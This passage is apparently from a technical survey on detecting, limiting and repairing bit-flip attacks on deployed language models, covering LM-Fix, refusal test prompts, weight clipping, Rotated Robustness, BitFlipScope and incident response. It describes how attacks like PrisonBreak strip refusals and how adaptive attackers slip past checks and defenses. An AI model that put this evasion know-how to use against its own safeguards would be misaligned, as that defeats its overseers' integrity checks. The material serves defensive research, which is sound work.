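| Llama 2 13B | float16 | 24.3% | 91.1% | 97.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

With a 200-token text, detection ranged from 91.1% to 99.8% across the ten models, and overhead ranged from 1.0% to 7.7%. The paper slightly overstates these results. Its abstract gives a detection rate above 94%, which is true of the average but not of five of the models. Elsewhere it reports over 98% for the 200-token text, but only Phi-4-mini reached that rate.

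Several flips are much easier to detect than one. If a check misses 5% of single flips and the misses are independent, it misses both of two flips 0.25% of the time and almost never misses all of 20. Tahmasivand and colleagues also tried the flips from PrisonBreak and Zahran's attack, 5 to 25 at a time, and caught all of them.

This test used only the FP8 version of Llama 3.2 3B. In Zahran's own experiments, 25 flips didn't make that version answer harmful requests any more often, so the attacks that LM-Fix caught may not have removed any refusals. LM-Fix would probably also catch attacks that do remove refusals, since they too make large changes to several weights, but this test doesn't show that.

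Most of the flips that LM-Fix missed were in the lowest bits of a weight. Tahmasivand and colleagues call these flips safe because they made no meaningful difference to perplexity. They are probably right about a single random flip that leaves the test output unchanged to the last digit. But perplexity alone is poor evidence of safety, since the attack that made Llama 3.2 3B praise Coca-Cola hardly changed the model's perplexity.

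The test may not use every weight. A language model looks up each token in a large table, and a 200-token text uses at most 200 of its rows. Unless the model uses the same table again in its last layer, a flip in any other row can't affect the test. In a mixture-of-experts model, a type the paper doesn't test, the text may also leave some experts unused. An operator could hash these parts separately.

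Tahmasivand and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker, who would have to find flips that change the model's answers to harmful requests without changing a single digit of the test output. That seems difficult if the text is secret and uses most of the weights. But relying on that difficulty without testing it would be unwise, because Coalson and colleagues got past other kinds of defenses once their search took those defenses into account.

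Comparing exact numbers can also cause false alarms. A graphics card may add the same numbers in a different order when it handles several requests at once, which can change the last digits of the result. When Yamamoto and Matsuura changed which requests ran together, without flipping any bits, 11% of the answers to programming problems changed. LM-Fix proposes running the test alongside users' requests, which could therefore raise alarms about intact weights unless the software always calculates in the same order. The paper gives no rate of false alarms. It would be safer to run the test text alone and to check that a restart doesn't change the expected result.

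Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that checking less often is also enough, because researchers had needed about 30 hours per memory bank to produce a useful flip on a graphics card. GPUThor, which can take over a card in about a minute, has since made this argument out of date.

The results with a one-token text suggest that hashing deserves more attention. That test had an overhead of 0.3% to 0.7%, close to the estimated 0.5% for reading all the weights once per 200-token answer, and found between 8% and 48% of single flips. A hash or keyed code that ran at the speed of the memory would have about the same overhead and find practically all of them. LM-Fix, however, is easier to add to an existing service because it uses calculations the serving program already does, and it can reveal lasting faults in the calculation itself. The table compares LM-Fix with three checks of the stored bytes.

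| Check | Cost of one run | Longest delay | Single flips found | What an adaptive attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of all the weights | One read of the weights, plus heavy arithmetic | One interval | Practically all | Control of the check or its reference |
| Plain checksums, a tenth of the blocks per round in fixed order | A tenth of a read | Ten rounds | All | Extra flips that cancel in the sum |
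| Keyed codes for all blocks | One read, plus light or heavy arithmetic | One interval | Practically all | The key, or control of the check |
| LM-Fix with 200 tokens | 1.0–7.7% of the time for a 200-token answer | None if answers wait for the check | 91.1–99.8% | Flips that leave the test output unchanged |

### Testing refusals with harmful prompts

An operator can also ask the model a few harmful questions and see whether it still refuses. In PrisonBreak's tests of Llama 2 7B, the intact model answered 1.26% of the harmful requests and the altered model 86.79%. We can use these rates to estimate how well the check works. Suppose the operator sends five harmful prompts and raises an alarm if the model answers at least two.

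A false alarm requires the intact model to answer two or more of the five. If the answers are independent, the probability is

1 − 0.9874⁵ − 5 × 0.0126 × 0.9874⁴ ≈ 0.0015

The operator misses the attack if the altered model answers none or only one, with probability

0.1321⁵ + 5 × 0.8679 × 0.1321⁴ ≈ 0.0014

The miss rate and the false alarm rate are both about 0.15%, which is low for a test of only five questions. A threshold of one would make misses even rarer, but it would raise a false alarm in about 6% of tests on an intact model.

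However, the answers may not be independent. The altered model still refused 21 of the 159 requests, which may have shared a subject or wording. If the five test prompts are so similar that the model answers either all or none of them, the chance of a miss rises from 0.14% to 13%. Using prompts with different subjects and styles reduces this risk.

Until the weights change, an operator who repeats the same five prompts every hour learns almost nothing new, because a model that always chooses the most likely token will usually give the same answers. Drawing new prompts from a large collection for each test gives a better chance of finding an attack that the first five missed.

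The calculation also assumes that the attack makes the model answer every request. After ten flips, Llama 2 7B answered 62.9% of the requests, and the five-prompt test would miss the attack 6.7% of the time. The pulse on the Jetson AGX Thor is harder to detect, since only about 35% of Llama 3.2 1B's answers were unsafe afterward. At that rate, a test that counted unsafe answers would miss the attack 43% of the time.

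Counting lost refusals works better in that case. Llama failed to refuse about 70% of the requests after the pulse, although many of its answers were vague or garbled. A test based on refusals would miss the attack only about 3% of the time. A simple search for refusal phrases may be good enough. It would count nonsense as a lost refusal, but an operator wants an alarm for nonsense too. The phrases have to suit the model. Horvath and colleagues found that a keyword list recognized only 50 refusals by the intact Gemma 3 1B, while their two judges counted 93 and 91, because Gemma often begins with a few sympathetic words and declines later.

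The test can't detect changes that don't affect refusals. A model altered to recommend one vendor whenever someone mentions sneakers may refuse all five harmful prompts exactly as before. An operator can add prompts about facts, opinions and tool use, but can't cover every subject an attacker might choose.

An adaptive attacker can also choose bit flips that leave the model's answers to the test prompts unchanged. PrisonBreak's search already tries to preserve the model's answers to a list of everyday prompts, and an attacker who knew the harmful test prompts could add them to that list, along with the model's refusals. The operator should therefore keep the test prompts secret and make them look like ordinary requests.

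The prompts take longer than a full read of the weights. If the GPU processes all five together and generates 50 tokens for each, it reads the weights about 50 times, which takes roughly 0.9 seconds at the A6000's speed. The main advantage of the prompts is that anyone who can use the model can send them. A customer of a hosted service can't hash the weights but can test refusals, although the provider may send the test prompts to a different copy of the model than the one that answers the customer's other requests.

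### Faults that leave the weights intact

A weight check finds only damage that is still present when it runs. In *FATCAT*, the electromagnetic pulses that changed single answers did not change the stored weights. In the simulation of one such fault, the damage was in the attention data, the record of a request that the model keeps while writing its answer. The answer began with a stray exclamation mark, and the intact weights then produced the rest from a record that no longer held the prompt in the upper layers.

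Hashing the weights before and after an answer would not reveal a transient fault in the cache or arithmetic. According to its abstract, LM-Fix covers such faults, but it can detect one only if the fault lasts until the test text runs. Processing every request twice and comparing the results would catch most transient faults, but would take about twice as much computation.

Flips can also change the program that runs the model. Many serving programs compile parts of their code while they run and keep the results for reuse. At each step, code on the main processor decides which compiled part to use and whether to send work to the graphics card. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that flipping one bit of this code can reverse such a decision. The attack used Rowhammer on a computer whose main memory had no error correction, and it required no knowledge of the model.

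One kind of flip made all four models that Wang and colleagues tested produce gibberish. Another made the models 97 to 125 times slower without changing any token of the answer. Qwen3 8B, for example, took 106 seconds instead of 0.85. They don't report that either kind of flip weakened the models' refusals.

They also tested LM-Fix on a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights. LM-Fix found and repaired all four weight flips they made, a small but useful confirmation by a separate group. It didn't stop the attacks on the code, and the model still returned gibberish after one flip and took 184 times as long after the other.

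Wang and colleagues don't say whether LM-Fix raised an alarm over the gibberish. It should have if the test text went through the same faulty code, but it would have found no damaged weights to repair. Comparing outputs can't detect the slowdown, because the outputs are correct. An operator can detect it by timing the answers, and can hash the program's code in memory as well as the weights.

### Flips in stored attention data

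The KV cache, which holds attention data in memory, keeps a single copy for text that many requests share. In November 2026, Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how much harm flipping a bit there can do. They used software to flip bits in vLLM while it ran Qwen3 8B, choosing bits that change a value only moderately or reverse its sign.

Most changed answers were still correct. When a flip in the top mantissa bit changed a correct answer to a programming problem, it made the answer wrong in only 2.3% of cases. The figure was 6.0% for difficult multiple-choice questions and 59% for trivia. A short factual answer has little room for rewording, which may explain part of the difference. (The scoring also counted some reworded answers as wrong. By the researchers' own reading, the figure for trivia should be 47%.)

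In one experiment on refusals, the shared instructions told the model not to give medical advice. The researchers tested each of 30 flips of the top mantissa bit on 89 medical questions that the model normally declined. In 12 of the 2,670 cases, or 0.45%, the model declined correctly but then added a medical claim, for example that redness can be a sign of an infection that needs treatment. All 12 cases involved the same two questions. This effect is much weaker than PrisonBreak's, and the attacker couldn't choose which questions it affected.

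The flips mostly worsened answers to questions that the intact model also sometimes got wrong, so an operator who found a wrong answer would have little reason to suspect the memory. Yamamoto and Matsuura therefore recommend checking the stored data. Their method computes a checksum when the serving program first stores a block of attention data and checks the block against it before each use. In their earlier work, the method detected all 120 flips they made, with no false alarms and negligible loss of speed.

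This checksum can't replace a check of the weights. The model computes the attention data while it runs, so there is no published reference to compare it with. If the weights are already damaged when the model computes the data, the checksum will protect the wrong values. The checksum also misses a flip that happens after a block is checked but before it is used, though this affects only the requests the model is processing at that moment.

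Yamamoto and Matsuura reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers on April 8, 2026, and proposed a patch. The maintainers declined it because they thought the threat implausible in current deployments. Their view is reasonable for servers whose accelerators have HBM or don't run other customers' programs. Even on vulnerable cards, nobody has yet shown that an attacker can flip a bit in attention data that stays in memory for long. Their view is less convincing for a shared workstation card with error correction off, which meets the other conditions for the attack. The checksum would also catch accidental flips.

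### Protecting the check

The reference values need protection too. If the operator keeps them in the same memory as the weights, a random flip in them causes a false alarm, which is inconvenient but safe. But an attacker who can write freely to that memory could replace the weights and update an ordinary hash to match. Horvath and colleagues recommend keeping the reference in secure storage. If the operator uses a keyed code, the key has to be out of the attacker's reach, so it can't be stored beside the weights.

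The program that compares the values can also fail. The comparison usually ends in a single decision to continue or raise an alarm, however long the hash is, and a flipped bit in the code could reverse that decision. Wang and colleagues warn that attackers have used Rowhammer this way against checks in cryptographic software. They suggest making important decisions twice and protecting the memory pages that contain the code.

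It helps to have a second machine make the comparison and raise an alarm if a scheduled report doesn't arrive, since the checking program may have crashed or been disabled. The second machine can also send a new random number each time for the first to include in its calculation, so that a program can't reuse an old correct answer. The operator can occasionally corrupt a spare block of memory on purpose to confirm that the check reports it.

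None of these checks is reliable against an attacker with full control of the host, which GPUBreach achieved. Such an attacker could keep an intact copy of the weights and direct the check to it while users talk to an altered model. Only hardware that the attacker can't reprogram could then be trusted to report which weights the model is using.

Encrypting the memory cannot replace any of these checks, and the pulses in *FATCAT* worked even though the memory was encrypted. The Jetson boards use AES-XTS, which turns each 16-byte block into another 16-byte block. Every possible encrypted block decrypts to something, so the hardware cannot detect an altered one.

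To detect the change, the hardware would have to store a keyed code with the data and check it at every read. An 8-byte code for every 64 bytes of data would increase memory use by an eighth. The code would also have to depend on the data's address and on a protected count of how many times the data has changed. Otherwise, an attacker who could write to the memory chips might put back an old block together with its old, valid code.

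## Limiting the damage and restoring the model

Between a flip and the next integrity check, the model answers with damaged weights. Some defenses are designed to reduce the harm flips do during that time. They can work without detecting the flips, but an attacker who knows the defense may be able to choose flips whose harm it doesn't reduce.

### Bounds on activations and weights

One way to limit the damage from a bit flip is to block extreme values. Ranger, a 2021 method, does this for activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. It records the range of activations on normal inputs and, as *RangeGuard* describes, keeps later activations within that range. For example, if a flipped weight makes an activation jump to 20,000, Ranger lowers it to the highest value it recorded.

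Ranger did not lower PrisonBreak's average success rate, which was 87.2% with and without it when Coalson and colleagues applied it to the output of every block in three models. They suggest that a language model's normal activations include values so large that the damaged ones stay within Ranger's bounds. In the small model OPT-125M, for example, one channel (a fixed position in the list of activations) reaches about 6, while its neighbors mostly stay within 0.2 of zero. If one range covers the whole layer, a damaged value in a neighboring channel can grow thirtyfold and still be within that range.

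Bounds on weights worked better at first. Before each answer, the researchers reset any weight that had left its layer's original range to the nearest limit of that range. A weight of −7168 might become −0.5, which is still wrong but does far less damage. The bounds cut average attack success from 87.2% to 9.6%. With them, Llama 2 7B answered 2 of the 159 harmful requests, the same number as the intact model.

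An adaptive attacker who chose flips that kept each weight within its layer's range brought attack success back to 70.2%. Guo's attack on factual answers and the one-flip attack in *SBFA* already kept weights within this range, so clipping would not undo their flips.

Clipping the weights to their original range before every answer requires reading all of them, which takes about as much memory traffic as a full integrity check. The check also detects flips that leave a weight within that range. An operator who clips weights anyway should treat every correction as an alarm, because an intact model has no weights outside that range.

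### Defenses against harmful answers

Coalson and colleagues also tested two defenses designed to counter malicious prompts. SafeDecoding makes safe tokens more likely by using a version of the model with extra safety fine-tuning. Intention Analysis adds an instruction to examine the user's intention before answering. The table gives average attack success for all four defenses. Each average covers three models, but the first two rows use a different set of models from the last two.

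| Defense | No defense | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger | 87.2% | 87.2% | not tested |
| Weight clipping | 87.2% | 9.6% | 70.2% |
| SafeDecoding | 88.9% | 41.5% | 86.0% |
| Intention Analysis | 88.9% | 7.8% | 88.7% |

With SafeDecoding, the original attack's success rate ranged from 11.3% on Llama 3 8B to 73.0% on Llama 2 7B. Intention Analysis was very effective against the original attack, which Coalson and colleagues think is because its prompt changes the model's output so much that flips chosen without the prompt stop working. When the attacker chose flips with the prompt in place, the success rate on Llama 3 8B reached 91.2%, slightly higher than the 86.8% without any defense.

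An operator could write a different prompt and keep it secret. That might preserve some of the benefit, but these tests don't measure whether it does, and users sometimes get a model to reveal its instructions.

### What a new defense has to show

An operator who judged the four defenses only by the original attack would have picked Intention Analysis as the best. Replaying old flips shows only whether those flips still work, so to evaluate a defense, researchers have to repeat the whole search on the defended model, with an attacker who knows how the defense works.

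They should also report how many flips the new attack needs and how much it reduces the model's utility. Coalson and colleagues give only success rates for these tests, so a defense may have made the attack harder without this appearing in their table. Raising the number of flips from 20 to 200 could be valuable on a card with few weak cells, even if the attack eventually succeeds.

The evaluation has to measure refusals, because PrisonBreak barely lowers accuracy. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) also concludes that the drop in accuracy doesn't fully describe a bit-flip attack's effects. The evaluation must also test the intact model with the defense on, since a prompt that makes the model more cautious may lead it to refuse harmless requests.

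Researchers need to say which stored values they assume the attacker can change. If they exclude scale factors or the defense's own data, their result holds only where something else protects those values.

### Rotated Robustness

In *Rotated Robustness*, first published in March 2026, Deng Liu and Song Chen try to remove the conditions that make a single flip disastrous. If a flip changes a weight by ΔW, and that weight multiplies the activation x, the layer's output changes by

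Δy = x · ΔW

The same flip therefore does about 30 times as much damage in OPT-125M's outlier channel, where x is about 6, as in a channel where x is 0.2.

Liu and Chen examined three bit flips, each enough to ruin a model. One of them raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity from 5.2 to about 21,800. All three hit weights attached to channels whose peak activations were in the top 0.3% of their layer. This fits the explanation, though three cases chosen by hand are limited evidence.

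The defense spreads large activations over many channels. It multiplies the activations X by a matrix Q, and the weights W by the transpose of Q:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW), where QQᵀ = I

The two changes cancel, so the layer computes the same output apart from rounding. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length.

Suppose a layer has two channels with activations 6 and 0 and weights 0.1 and 0.3. Its output is 6 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.6. The basic step of the rotation replaces a pair of numbers a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The activations become 4.24 and 4.24, the weights become 0.28 and −0.14, and the output is still 0.6. If a bit flip then adds 1 to the first weight, the output is off by 4.24, compared with 6 without the rotation.

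Further steps combine more channels. After d steps, an activation x has spread over 2ᵈ channels, and its contribution to each has the size

|x| / 2^(d/2)

In a layer with 4,096 channels, twelve steps spread an activation of 6 over all the channels and divide it by 64, so it contributes about 0.09 to each.

The rotation spreads the damage more evenly, so fewer flips are catastrophic, but it doesn't reduce the total. It preserves the sum of the squared activations, so a flip in a channel that used to have small activations may now do more harm. If every flip changed its weight by the same amount, the average squared error from a random flip would stay the same.

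To save time, Liu and Chen rank the channels by their peak activation on sample text, then mix the most sensitive ones fully and the others less. They rotate the weights once, before quantizing them to INT8, but the model has to rotate the activations every time it runs.

The choice of channels matters a great deal. After 100 chosen flips, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 5.3 with this ranking and 181,000 with the same amount of mixing but randomly assigned channels.

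### How well the rotation worked

Liu and Chen counted a model as failed when its perplexity rose above 100. These are their three main tests:

| Test | Without defense | With Rotated Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips, 1,000 trials on each of four models | 0.1–3.4% of trials failed | No failures |
| Up to 100 chosen flips in each of eight models | All failed, after 2–18 flips | Two failed, after 79 and 99 flips |
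| Reproducing a known one-flip failure in three models | 1 flip | 1,906–12,197 flips |

The random test was severe, with about 15.5 million flips per trial in Llama 2 7B. Although there were no failures in 1,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

To test chosen flips, the researchers repeated the 2019 search on the rotated weights, as a fair evaluation requires. The attacker didn't know the details of the rotation but could use gradients computed on the protected model. After 100 flips, Qwen2.5 7B also kept close to its normal accuracy on three benchmarks.

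An attacker would need the thousands of flips in the last row to recreate one particular disturbance after the rotation has spread it over many weights. A different, much smaller set of flips might still ruin the model, and Liu and Chen say that their figures are not a lower limit.

They also compared their method with QuaRot, a rotation that other researchers had designed to improve quantization. QuaRot had no failures in the random test either, and it did as well as their method against chosen flips on five of the eight models. Recreating the known failures took even more flips with QuaRot than with their method. An operator whose quantized model already uses such a rotation may therefore have much of the same protection.

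On an Nvidia H200, a data-center accelerator, Rotated Robustness increased the size of the stored model by 0.1% to 0.6%. Processing a prompt took 5.2% to 14.1% longer, and generating a token took 0.5% to 9.8% longer. These slowdowns are far larger than the estimated 0.03% for checking all the weights every minute, but the rotation limits the damage immediately.

Liu and Chen measured only perplexity and accuracy. They didn't send harmful requests or run an attack that tried to remove refusals, so their results don't show that the rotation would stop PrisonBreak. An attacker could search the rotated model for flips that remove refusals, and those flips might not depend on outlier channels.

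The rotation would probably help less with float16 weights. Flipping the top exponent bit can make a weight 65,536 times larger, but full mixing in a layer with 4,096 channels makes an activation's contribution at most 64 times smaller. The tests also excluded flips in scale factors, word embeddings, normalization weights and the defense's own data. Horvath's simulations suggest that excluding scale factors is a serious omission.

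### Protecting only the most sensitive weights

Protecting every weight may be too expensive if it requires extra hardware or a second copy of the weights. Karamat and Chamon suggest concentrating on the weights that matter most for safety, but leave testing this to future work.

Selective protection makes sense against random faults because protecting some weights doesn't shift the faults to others. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES)* (2026) gives an example using BERT, an older language model, with one-bit weights. When 10% of the bits were flipped at random, protecting the most important 5% of the weights brought accuracy in one version almost back to normal. The paper calls this an upper limit because it assumes perfect protection for weights scattered throughout the model.

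An attacker can look for unprotected weights, as in the test of Flip-Agent with its best bits blocked. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes tests on models that control robots, in which a new search had to avoid the protected weights. When only the part that outputs the robot's actions was protected, three flips elsewhere still broke the model. With a better choice of protected weights, the model withstood 100 flips. But protecting 14% of the part that plans actions failed on another model, π0.

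It is hard to know which weights to protect in order to preserve refusals. Karamat and Chamon's results point to the down-projections, which contain about a fifth of Llama 2 7B's weights. Protecting all of them would still leave the value matrices exposed, where PrisonBreak made many of its flips.

If the attacker finds enough good targets among the unprotected weights, selective protection does little more than lengthen the attacker's search. Since a full check once a minute adds so little overhead, selective protection is better used alongside it than in place of it.

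### Reloading and repairing blocks

The safest way to restore a model is to reload all its weights from a verified copy. This removes every flip in the weights, including any that the check missed. Reading Llama 2 7B's 13.5 gigabytes from a drive at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 7 seconds, and a 140-gigabyte model takes 70 seconds. The operator should verify the file's signature before loading it, then compare the loaded weights with the trusted reference.

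An operator who hashes the weights in one-megabyte blocks can also replace only the damaged blocks. This saves little time when there is a local copy, but it can save hours on a remote device. Sending all of Llama 2 7B over a connection of 10 megabits per second would take three hours, while one block would take less than a second. LM-Fix, from Tahmasivand and colleagues, can also repair weights without a full reload. After any partial repair, the operator should check the entire model again.

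Some defenses correct flips without a separate copy. *SANAI* (2026) describes an error-correcting code whose extra bits fit inside the weights, so the model needs no additional memory. A secret key determines which weights are grouped together. In a test on an image classifier with 500 chosen flips, grouping neighboring weights put up to 14 flips in one group, more than the four the code could correct. Grouping by the secret key put at most three in any group, and the code corrected them all. The language-model tests measured perplexity and accuracy, so they don't show whether the code preserves refusals.

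Setting damaged weights to zero is riskier than restoring them. RADAR zeroes every group of weights in which it detects a change. Liu and Chen's random test averaged 1.2 flips per group of 512 weights, and RADAR erased so much that every model failed in every trial. That is an extreme case, but zeroing can also be dangerous on a small scale. Horvath's pulse silenced one matrix in Gemma 3 1B and removed about half of the model's refusals.

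### Locating the damage with BitFlipScope

*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, December 2025) offers two ways to find damaged weights. One compares the damaged model with an intact copy, and the other uses only the damaged model.

With an intact copy, the method gives both models the same input and compares their internal values after each block. It measures the difference at block i as

dᵢ = 1 − cos(hᵢ, hᵢ′)

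where hᵢ and hᵢ′ are the values in the intact and damaged models. The difference stays near zero until the damaged block and then jumps. The method next compares the parts of that block, hashes their weight matrices, and compares individual weights only where the hashes differ.

Karamat and colleagues tested single bit flips in four blocks each of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B and found the damaged part every time. Replacing the damaged matrix with its intact version fully restored accuracy.

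They calculate that their method reduces the number of comparisons from 1.88 billion to 16.8 million for an example model with 16 blocks. This overstates the saving because the count leaves out the work of running the models, which involves reading all the weights. An operator who already has a trusted hash for each block doesn't need the first stages, because the hashes show which blocks are damaged.

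The method for use without an intact copy is more original. Each block adds its result F(h) to the values h that pass through the model. BitFlipScope multiplies this result by a factor α:

h′ = h + αF(h)

It tries eight values of α between 0.6 and 1.4 for one block at a time and measures how much the model's loss changes on a set of test questions. For a healthy block, the loss usually changes only slightly. Strengthening a damaged block's contribution raises the loss sharply, while weakening it lowers the loss.

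The method adds up the sizes of these changes for each block and looks for a block whose total is far from the median. Karamat and colleagues found the damaged block in all eight single-flip cases, and 64 test questions were enough for the smaller model. They also found both damaged blocks in each of two examples with two faults. An intact copy of the smaller model caused no false alarms, but they don't say how many times they tested it.

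Without an intact copy, they couldn't restore the original weights, so they removed the damaged block's contribution entirely:

| Model | Intact accuracy | After one flip | After removing the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 3.2% | 51.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.0% | 3.9% | 56.0% |

This is a large improvement for a model that had almost stopped working. But the repaired models still score 10 and 13 points below the intact ones, and Karamat and colleagues didn't test their refusals. Horvath's results with silenced matrices are a good reason not to assume that a model repaired this way is safe to serve.

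The method may also fail to find an attack like PrisonBreak. It looks for a block that strongly affects the loss on MMLU questions, whereas PrisonBreak's flips were spread over several blocks and lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. Comparing the weights directly with an intact copy would find the flips.

### When to locate a fault instead of reloading

Karamat and colleagues argue that replacing all the weights is often impractical, because storage and networks are slow and saved copies can be corrupt. This argument is reasonable for a remote device, or for a model that has changed since it was last saved, but much less convincing for a server with a verified file on a local drive.

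Even then, finding the changed bits helps the operator work out what happened. One flip in an unimportant bit suggests an accident. Twenty flips in high exponent bits across different layers would be hard to explain without an attacker. If millions of weights have changed, somebody has probably written to the memory directly, and the operator has to treat the whole machine as compromised. The positions of the changed bits can also help identify faulty memory cells.

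Examining the damage doesn't have to delay the return to service. The operator can save a copy of the damaged weights, reload the model, and compare the copy with the original weights later.

### What to do after an alarm

The operator should first stop sending requests to the affected copy of the model. Other copies can continue if they pass a full check. If the model controls a robot, the robot has to reach a safe position before anyone disconnects the model. If the alarm came from a few test prompts, hashing the weights can show whether they have changed, but the copy should stay out of service until the cause is clear.

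The next step is to preserve evidence, because a restart erases the flips. The operator should save the weights in memory, the program's code, the memory error logs, and a record of who was using the hardware. Cached attention data may be useful too, but it can contain users' private text and needs the same protection as that text. If an attacker may control the host, the operator can't trust the host's tools to make an accurate copy. In that case, the operator should disconnect the machine from the network and have someone examine it from outside the running system.

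Then the operator can reload the model from a verified file and repeat the full check and the refusal tests before serving users. Resuming a copy that the system had swapped out to main memory isn't enough, since that copy may contain the same flips. If the host was compromised, the operator also has to reinstall its software and replace any passwords or keys stored on it.

The restored model should run on other hardware, because the old machine's weak cells will probably flip again and the attacker may still have access to the machine. Until other hardware is available, the operator should remove other users from the old machine, turn on error correction and check the weights more often. The operator should return the old machine to service only after testing its memory and finding out how the fault happened.

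If the flips look deliberate, related models need checking too. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* reports that flips chosen in a language model also cut accuracy by at least half in image-and-text models built on it.

The final task is to review the answers given since the weights last passed a full check. A handful of refusal tests can't replace that check, because a model with damaged weights can still pass them. At two requests per second, a nightly check can leave 172,800 answers to review, compared with 120 for a check every minute. If the fault was in cached attention data instead of the weights, only the answers to requests that shared the cached text need review.

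If there are too many answers to read, the operator can rerun the old requests on an intact copy of the model and compare the answers. Some differences will be harmless changes in wording, so reviewers should start with requests that only the damaged copy agreed to answer, and with actions such as payments or messages. The operator needs to tell users who received dangerous advice. It also has to delete or recompute any cached data, agent notes or training examples that the damaged copy produced, because reloading the weights doesn't correct them.
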